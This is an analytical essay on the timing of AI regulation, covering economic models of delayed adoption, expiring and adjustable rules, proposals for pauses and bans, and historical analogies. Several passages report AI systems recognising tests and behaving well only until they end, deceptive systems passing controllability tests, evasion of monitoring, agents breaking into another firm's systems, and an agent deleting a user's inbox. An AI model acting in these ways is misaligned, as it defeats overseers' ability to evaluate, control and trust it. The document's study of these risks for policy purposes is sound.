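Unlike the historical record, formal models can show how much delay is worth, given assumptions about how people learn of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. The disaster would damage every sector using the technology, and the damage would be greater the more capable the technology had become. Only some sectors could then switch back to the old technology.

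If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner acting for society should let a sector switch when:

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − G)]

O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g and G are their growth rates, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. A disaster is coming with probability μ and, if it is, arrives at a yearly rate λ. The sector will be unable to switch back with probability η. Damage is δ times N. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss, made up of the old output given up and the damage in excess of the new output.

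As years pass without a disaster, μ, the probability that one is coming, falls and more sectors can safely switch to the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. They also assume that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that damage would be one to five times output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

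Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because it makes a disaster more damaging and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. With these numbers, the first sectors switch after about 9 years under fast growth and 18 under slow growth, but the most dangerous sectors switch later under fast growth. Where potential damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption throughout.

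These decades depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equally good at first, which means early adopters gain almost nothing. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a reasonable simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they advise caution about their conclusions.

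Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The table below applies his equations to a simple example. Full adoption yields a benefit of 1 in each period, but causes harm of 3 in each period if AI is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. In the rows for waiting, research has a 50 per cent chance of finding any harm that exists, regardless of how many people use AI. The last two columns show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

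| How people learn of harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Probability of harm 30% | Probability of harm 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot learn | Either way | 100% | None |
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use | No | 59% | 46% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | None |
| By waiting | No | None | None |

A planner who cannot learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below a third. When harm shows up only in use and adoption is reversible, the planner should accept an expected loss at first to find out whether AI is safe, if the probability of harm is below about 49 per cent in this example. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 gives a formula with a higher threshold, apparently because of a sign error.) When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back under either kind of learning. A somewhat pessimistic planner should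 adopt AI in part of the economy if only use reveals harm, because waiting would teach nothing, but should not adopt it yet if waiting can reveal harm.

The two models therefore differ mainly in where evidence comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when they resemble real use, as they do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students may when they can use AI for their essays. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the harm these AI models could do.

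Adoption can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. In Gans's model, limited adoption is usually better than full adoption or none for harms like this, which appear in use and are hard to undo. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, he likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

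Companies may not choose this restraint themselves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The sectors where the technology could harm society most may even adopt it first, if the firms in them would lose little themselves.

### Rules written in ignorance

The main objection to early rules is that legislators must write them before they understand the technology, and some early laws have backfired. Laws can also become entrenched, as INSPIRE's data formats did, so governments should compare how hard a rule would be to reverse with how hard the technology would be to reverse. Supporters of early action respond by proposing rules that need little foresight or are easy to change.

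Disclosure rules require the least foresight, but officials must be able to understand and use what companies tell them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this kind of capacity now, because the stakes and uncertainty are high whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

Another option is for a developer or legislator to decide in advance which safeguards must follow if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. Bommasani and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic. In early 2025, its policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, the company reported a substantial probability that its next model would need the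 ASL-3 safeguards. In May, it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof of harm, but it had written the rule itself and judged when to apply it.

Triggers also need the right measure. A threshold based on the computing power used in training becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

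In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a formal case for adjustable rules. In their model, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. The regulator caps how far a firm may expand the technology in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly how it weighs gains against harms. The cap restrains a firm that is too eager to expand, but still lets a firm that privately learns of a danger stay below it, which also benefits society. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that regulators can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which would be difficult once many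 people have copies of a model. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), favours a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on experiments.

Governments can also write rules that expire. Acemoglu and Lensman propose that regulators keep a technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. They prove that, in their model, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. They call it a regulatory sandbox, but the EU's AI Act uses that term differently. As Eguiluz and colleagues explain, developers in the Act's sandboxes test systems under official supervision before release, and authorities can stop a test if serious risks appear.

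Under American pesticide law, regulators approve a product after studies of its toxicity, then re-evaluate it as knowledge changes. They can also grant conditional approvals and emergency exemptions, so farmers do not have to wait for perfect evidence.

A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so its opponents only have to block renewal. If Callander is right about the growth of interest groups, the industry will be better able to do that than it was when the law passed. A law with a compulsory review stays in force until someone changes it, which protects the public better against an entrenched industry but also keeps mistaken rules in place for longer. Expiry therefore suits rules that mainly risk blocking useful products, while review suits rules against harms that would be hard to undo.

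## The case that AI differs from earlier technologies and needs limits in advance

Laws that expire or come up for review assume that a government will still be able to act when the date arrives. Some people think advanced AI could remove that ability, because a later rule could not correct the mistake once people had lost control of a system. They want governments to set limits before anyone builds such a system, and to require developers to show that they can control it.

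Proponents of setting limits in advance argue that AI differs from steam, electricity and earlier computing because it can pursue goals, be copied at almost no cost and help build its own successors, and because it might replace human labour in most fields.

### General-purpose or revolutionary

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. Garfinkel thinks AI is becoming general-purpose and, like electricity, would normally transform economies, armies and politics only gradually. But AI could also be revolutionary if it eventually took over most of the work people do. He expects that this would bring unusually profound change, most comparable to the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

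AI could spread slowly through workplaces for years and still become revolutionary once it could do most jobs. So the forty years that factories took to benefit from electricity don't rule out an AI revolution. But a revolution need not be quick, since farming spread over thousands of years and industrialisation over generations. No government regulated either change as a whole, so neither offers much guidance on when to write rules.

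Some doubt that AI is so exceptional. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) that a mistaken belief in AI's uniqueness drives much of the demand for strict global rules. It points out that two centuries of great inventions have not caused widespread job losses or social instability. The economic historian Carlota Perez, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2024), expects AI to transform many industries but sees it as part of a computing revolution that began half a century ago.

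People have made similar predictions before. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson, in the memorandum *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. American employment grew for decades afterwards. This is a good reason to distrust general claims that a technology is unprecedented, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI has properties that earlier machines lacked.

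### Systems that pursue goals

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it may delegate tasks to other agents. Employers have similar trouble with employees, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Employers usually deal with it by rewarding good work, monitoring it and punishing breaches. Kolt doubts that these remedies will be enough for agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

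Automatic control is probably the closest earlier technology to AI agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a water clock of about 250 BCE that regulated its own flow. The trading programs involved in the Flash Crash also acted without human approval, but exchanges could halt them all at once. An agent that devises its own methods may find one that nobody thought to forbid. The paper therefore argues that people should decide how much control to give up before building an agent, and it distinguishes five levels of autonomy.

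| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the whole program runs |
| Router | Which path the program takes | The possible paths, and how each step works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a step, by choosing a tool and its inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
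| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product claims, industry surveys, news articles and research, and considered how an AI agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. Agents with more autonomy can help with more tasks, but they pose greater risks to safety, security and privacy. Developers control the code available to agents up to the multi-step level of autonomy, so they can stop an agent from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

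They support this with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error. The case supports keeping people in charge of grave decisions, but it doesn't specifically support a ban on agents that write their own code, because those computers did not write their own code. Coding agents now do so routinely, so much depends on whether the constraints around them hold. Those constraints failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

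Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made a related argument about highly capable agents that plan over long periods, writing in *Science* in 2024 with Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and others. Testing such an agent under realistic conditions could be dangerous, but in a confined test the agent might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. They proposed that governments ban the development of sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

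### Copies at almost no cost

Training a leading model is expensive, but copying its finished weights costs very little. The same is true of all software, and the nearest precedent for copies that spread out of control is Robert Morris's self-copying program of 1988. No agency was watching for such an event, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), and the first Computer Emergency Response Team was created in response to it. Engineers could study and block Morris's program because it could not change its methods, but copies of a capable agent might find ways around each new defence.

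David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, thinks the ease of copying AI weakens rules that govern only how people use it. In his newspaper column *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, Krueger (2026) suggests several such rules, which could require developers to give each system a clearly defined purpose, show that it suits that purpose, and report statistics that reveal when people use it for something else. But anyone can download powerful models and the software that turns a chatbot into an agent, so Krueger doubts that governments can stop people from handing control to agents. He therefore wants enforceable international limits on how capable AI becomes.

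Copies of a model still need computers to run on. Krueger and other supporters of strict limits see advanced chips as the physical bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI lacks. Chips are easier to track than weights, but the argument weakens if developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips.

### Systems that help to build their successors

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people decided what to build, and factories had to make the new chips. If AI could do most of the research needed to improve AI, progress might speed up even before new factories were built. Governments would then have less time to respond to what they learned.

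Evidence on the pace of development comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss:

loss = the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for that later model.

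In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one, which is less time than most legislatures would need to write and pass a major law.

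AI as a whole may not be improving seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most improvement in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure misses, so the old rate understates earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI made the measurements.

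The recent acceleration may not last, either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had been unable to use before. That would produce a sudden jump even if AI had done none of the research. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The loss data are therefore better evidence of rapid progress than of self-improvement.

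METR has also studied self-improvement more directly. It found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but the public version of the study omits some of the key findings. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later.

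*METR introduces a new metric*, published by The Decoder, describes another METR test, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the two best AI models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both.

Even capable AI systems that do AI research might need more chips to keep speeding up progress, because some improvements to training methods work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judges that this would probably slow self-improvement only a little, but asks companies to publish the data needed to check. Publishing it would help whether or not that judgment is right, because without it governments might learn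 that AI was driving its own progress only when they had little time left to act.

### Replacing human labour

No earlier invention replaced people in most kinds of work. Workers displaced by machines could often move to other jobs, or their children could. Horses may be a closer comparison, because they had no other work to move to when engines replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960.

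Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and make laws, but some of their political power comes from their work. Acemoglu and Johnson credit organising with spreading the gains from industrialisation, but it would achieve little if owners no longer needed workers. Krueger warns in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that people could lose control of society gradually as well as through a sudden AI revolt. If so, governments would need to protect people's incomes and political influence while workers still had bargaining power.

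Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability differs from power, which is the ability to affect the world. For example, a model that can draft a contract has no authority to sign it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that AI performs much worse in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than in prominent forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most workers.

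The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring about control, because people can give a great deal of power to an unreliable system. Krueger describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had to run to her computer when an agent with access to her email began deleting her inbox. The distinction therefore supports limits on what agents can access, even if it weakens the argument for limits on how capable they become.

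### Limits on autonomy, pauses and bans

The argument for advance limits is strongest when all four properties occur together. Morris's program could copy itself but not plan, and trading programs could make decisions but not spread. If a capable agent could both plan and copy itself, switching off one copy might not stop it, and improved successors might defeat defences designed for earlier versions. Under the simple rule for deciding whether to wait, even a modest probability of this could justify strict limits, because the harm would be almost impossible to reverse. Krueger thinks human extinction could be more likely than not unless governments change course, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for any such estimate.

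The mildest proposal is to limit agents' autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways for people to override agents and new methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree to pause at a limit based on loss and other measures until they reach a specified safety milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. He points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

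A limit on loss could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 for capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scored 149, while GPT-4o had a similar loss but scored 127.

Computing power has similar weaknesses as a measure. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold above which California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier". Kaplan would instead combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

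Voluntary limits may fail if one developer ignores them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite a scientific consensus that it was too early to try. China criminalized the practice only afterwards.

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, thinks slowing down would leave the risk in place. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide but allow other AI development to continue. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill on September 8, 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international agreement. Krueger would go further. In Fortune (2026), he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating advanced chips. He told Democracy Now!'s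 *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that "we just don't know how to build it safely".

Miotti's ban would block fewer useful systems than Krueger's shutdown, but it would be harder to apply. Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Regulators cannot check whether a system meets this definition before it exists, so they would have to ban something they could measure earlier, such as a level of loss or computing power. They would then face the same difficulty as with GPT-4.5 and o3. They could instead require developers to prove that a system is controllable, but they would still need a test that a deceptive system could not pass.

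Limits can also concentrate control. Officials enforcing a ban on advanced chips would need to know who had the chips and what they were used for, and a government might exempt its own armed forces. One government can already have considerable power over access to AI. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both.

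A ban that applied to everyone would leave no government or company as the only one with the most powerful systems, whereas licences could protect those already ahead. But a ban would require rival governments to accept inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected American terms for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Agreement looks difficult now too. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*.

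## What comparisons with earlier technologies can and cannot show

People on every side of the debate about timing argue from history. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on past technological revolutions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, mainly the slow spread of electricity. Bommasani and colleagues rely on tobacco and the early internet, while supporters of strict limits often cite nuclear weapons. Every comparison emphasises some features of AI and obscures others, so the choice of comparison can determine what policy someone recommends.

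Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what unintended effects it has. Comparing AI to electricity emphasises industry and inequality, while comparing it to nuclear weapons emphasises rivalry between states. Calling AI a product suggests regulating it under product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development.

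Comparisons can also affect legal liability. An American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may share some of that protection, but if they treat it as a producer of new content, the maker may be liable for its false statements. Still, a metaphor's influence has limits. In a 2011 experiment, people who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher law enforcement than people who read it described as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it.

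### What researchers take from nuclear history

The comparison with nuclear technology is among the most common and influential. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use it. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. These criteria favour writers who found the comparison useful, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use it than of how often it is sound.

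Some of the works study the first years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew a bomb might be possible but nobody had built one. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their findings secret, but a French team published the crucial measurements in 1939. Soviet spies later obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because even with wartime security, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

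A second body of work concerns rivalry between states. Most researchers in this area reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since AI has so many civilian uses, but they borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to attack one another's AI infrastructure to deter any of them from seeking dominance through AI. Another group modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

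Proposals for international AI institutions often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" doubt that governments could copy the agency directly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead its development, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. Several researchers therefore propose controlling advanced chips, much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs.

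Researchers who study domestic safety rules are more optimistic. They draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines, and recommend that developers show risks stay below a set limit and report accidents and near misses. These recommendations have a firmer basis than most, because regulators have overseen many reactors and aircraft for decades, whereas the world has had only one nuclear arms race between superpowers.

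Critics usually object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare, but Hatz replies that a poorly fitting analogy can still be useful in three ways. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI differs. It can help people avoid policies that failed, or that succeeded only because of something AI lacks. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that a particular policy would work for AI.

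### Four technologies and how governments handled them

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people already wanted to apply the rules for these technologies to AI, and because they differ enough to offer varied lessons. He limits the comparison to generative AI.

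| Technology | Serious safety or security risks | Both civilian and military uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical things to control | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can track |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | Low-risk |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | None; a warning about controlling dangerous AI that is easy to build |
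| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Dangerous but easy to build |

Nuclear weapons are his main example of success. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have acquired them, and South Africa later gave them up. Nobody has used them in war since 1945. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, agreed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and later restricted trade in nuclear materials and missiles. These controls focused on things inspectors could track. Secrecy worked less well, and the American monopoly ended in 1949 with the first Soviet test.

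The success was partial. Countries with nuclear weapons still modernise them and sometimes threaten to use them. The American Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, spread civilian nuclear technology and probably helped more countries move towards a bomb, but it also produced important parts of today's system of nuclear controls.

Vermeer's main example of failure is encryption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite as a warning. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for such research and warned an engineering society that a symposium would break arms-export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to academics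 in 1979. The two sides agreed that the government could review some research on security grounds, within limits.

This agreement broke down as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies felt excluded from its decisions. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had removed most of the export controls. By then American companies had probably lost sales to foreign rivals, while determined users abroad had obtained strong encryption anyway.

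Some of the damage outlasted the export controls. To comply with them, engineers had built deliberately weak options into technical standards. These options were still causing security flaws in 2015, and they contributed to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. Repealing a mistaken rule may therefore not end the harm, because products designed to comply with it can remain in use.

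Efforts to govern genetic engineering include both a success and a failure. After scientists developed recombinant DNA techniques in the early 1970s, some feared that altered microbes could spread and cause cancer. Many scientists voluntarily stopped their experiments. A committee then called for a worldwide moratorium on certain experiments, and university and industrial laboratories observed it. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under specific restrictions. American guidelines soon reflected their recommendations.

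A similar approach failed with CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool developed by 2013. Scientists called for a moratorium on changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. He had ignored his colleagues' warnings and broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known of his work and not stopped him. When some scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists opposed it.

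Vermeer attributes the difference mainly to agreement among researchers. Those at Asilomar belonged to a fairly small community and discussed technical safety questions. Embryo editing raised harder ethical questions, involved many more people and attracted more commercial interest. He concludes that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail unless people first agreed on the risks, and notes that even many of the people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it.

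He is less convincing when he matches technologies to kinds of AI. Dangerous AI that anyone could build on ordinary computers would have all the traits he lists for encryption, but he recommends the approach used for genetic engineering. Regulators of genetic engineering could make rules for cell cultures, laboratories and patients, and such AI would involve none of these. He seems to prefer genetic engineering here because its rules worked better, but that doesn't show that the comparison fits.

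Matching AI to an earlier technology also requires knowing how dangerous AI will be. The internet counts as low-risk in the table because few people foresaw dangers to human safety or national security when it began. A regulator using the table in 1974 would have chosen light rules for the internet and missed the problems that appeared later. Collingridge's dilemma therefore also applies to choosing a comparison.

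### How historical comparisons go wrong

People can easily choose a historical case that suits a conclusion they have already reached. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses nuclear history to support clear federal rules on AI. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, uses the history of encryption to argue that export controls on AI models will fail. Both histories are real, but neither can show that it is the right comparison for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that people who propose international AI institutions list many models from other fields but seldom examine their relevance in detail.

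The habit of arguing from historical comparisons is older than AI. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the 1965 debate over Vietnam in President Lyndon Johnson's administration was ultimately about which past conflict the war resembled.

Even a well-chosen case usually has only one outcome. Nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how often nuclear weapons would stay unused. Ord partly avoids this problem by studying the bomb projects of all five major powers in the Second World War, which he calls "something of a natural experiment". The comparison shows, for instance, that nearly every power could recognise that a bomb was possible, but few could organise the work. But the five projects were not independent. British scientists had to tell the Americans that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, and the Soviet Union learned a great deal from spies.

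Comparing the two moratoria on genetic research has a similar limit. The comparison is more informative than studying either moratorium alone, but the two differed in size, subject and commercial interest, so it cannot show which difference mattered most.

It is also hard to know what would have happened under another policy. Nuclear treaties look successful compared with Kennedy's forecast of up to 25 nuclear powers, but they deserve less credit if he overestimated the danger. *Lawfare* calls American limits on chip exports a failure because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of tightening restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

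*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that a pause in AI development would probably make little long-term difference. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it. This is plausible, but the history contains too many accidents for anyone to be confident. By Ord's account, the American programme spent three years under a badly run committee, whose head filed away a vital British report without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. The government then committed fully and spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

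Another common mistake is to learn only from technologies that survived. Few people remember the weapons that countries abandoned, so new technologies can look harder to stop than they were. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas lists many abandoned projects. Countries began or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

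Maas accepts that governments sometimes abandoned these projects because they would never have worked, or at least because officials believed that. But officials and engineers can be wrong about what will work. American, British and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium during the Second World War. Small teams made them work soon afterwards with fairly minor changes, and Ord reports that they became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

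These cases support only modest optimism about restraint in AI. Many abandoned projects needed years of work before they could produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. AI companies compete and can sell each new model, which makes it much harder for any of them to stop.

### The same failed plan, opposite advice

People can draw opposite conclusions about timing from the history of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Other countries would have had to accept intrusive inspections while the United States kept its bombs for the time being. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and in 1952 the United Nations closed the commission responsible for the talks. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the proposed body.

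According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet atomic test effectively ended the chance of a central atomic authority. If so, governments should agree on controls before rivals have the technology, because they may not be able to later. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* gives some support to this view. It found that radical plans for control can win broad backing when people face an extreme danger, although that backing may be weak or cynical.

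Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, drew nearly the opposite lesson. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance. In their account, the 1968 treaty succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, an early agreement on AI is unlikely to last, and governments may have to wait until the major powers see a common interest in restraint.

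The failure of the actual plan cannot show which reading is right, because that depends on whether the Soviet Union would have accepted fairer terms in 1946. Under either reading, the failure supports the narrower conclusion that a country that is behind will distrust an agreement that keeps it behind. This probably applies to AI too, because the distrust comes from rivalry between states and not from anything peculiar to uranium.

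### A test for whether a lesson transfers

Counting similarities and differences does not show whether a lesson from an earlier technology applies to AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten ways in which AI resembles nuclear weapons and ten in which it differs, but a single difference can matter more than all ten similarities. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise argues that listing what is distinctive about AI does not produce a workable way to govern it.

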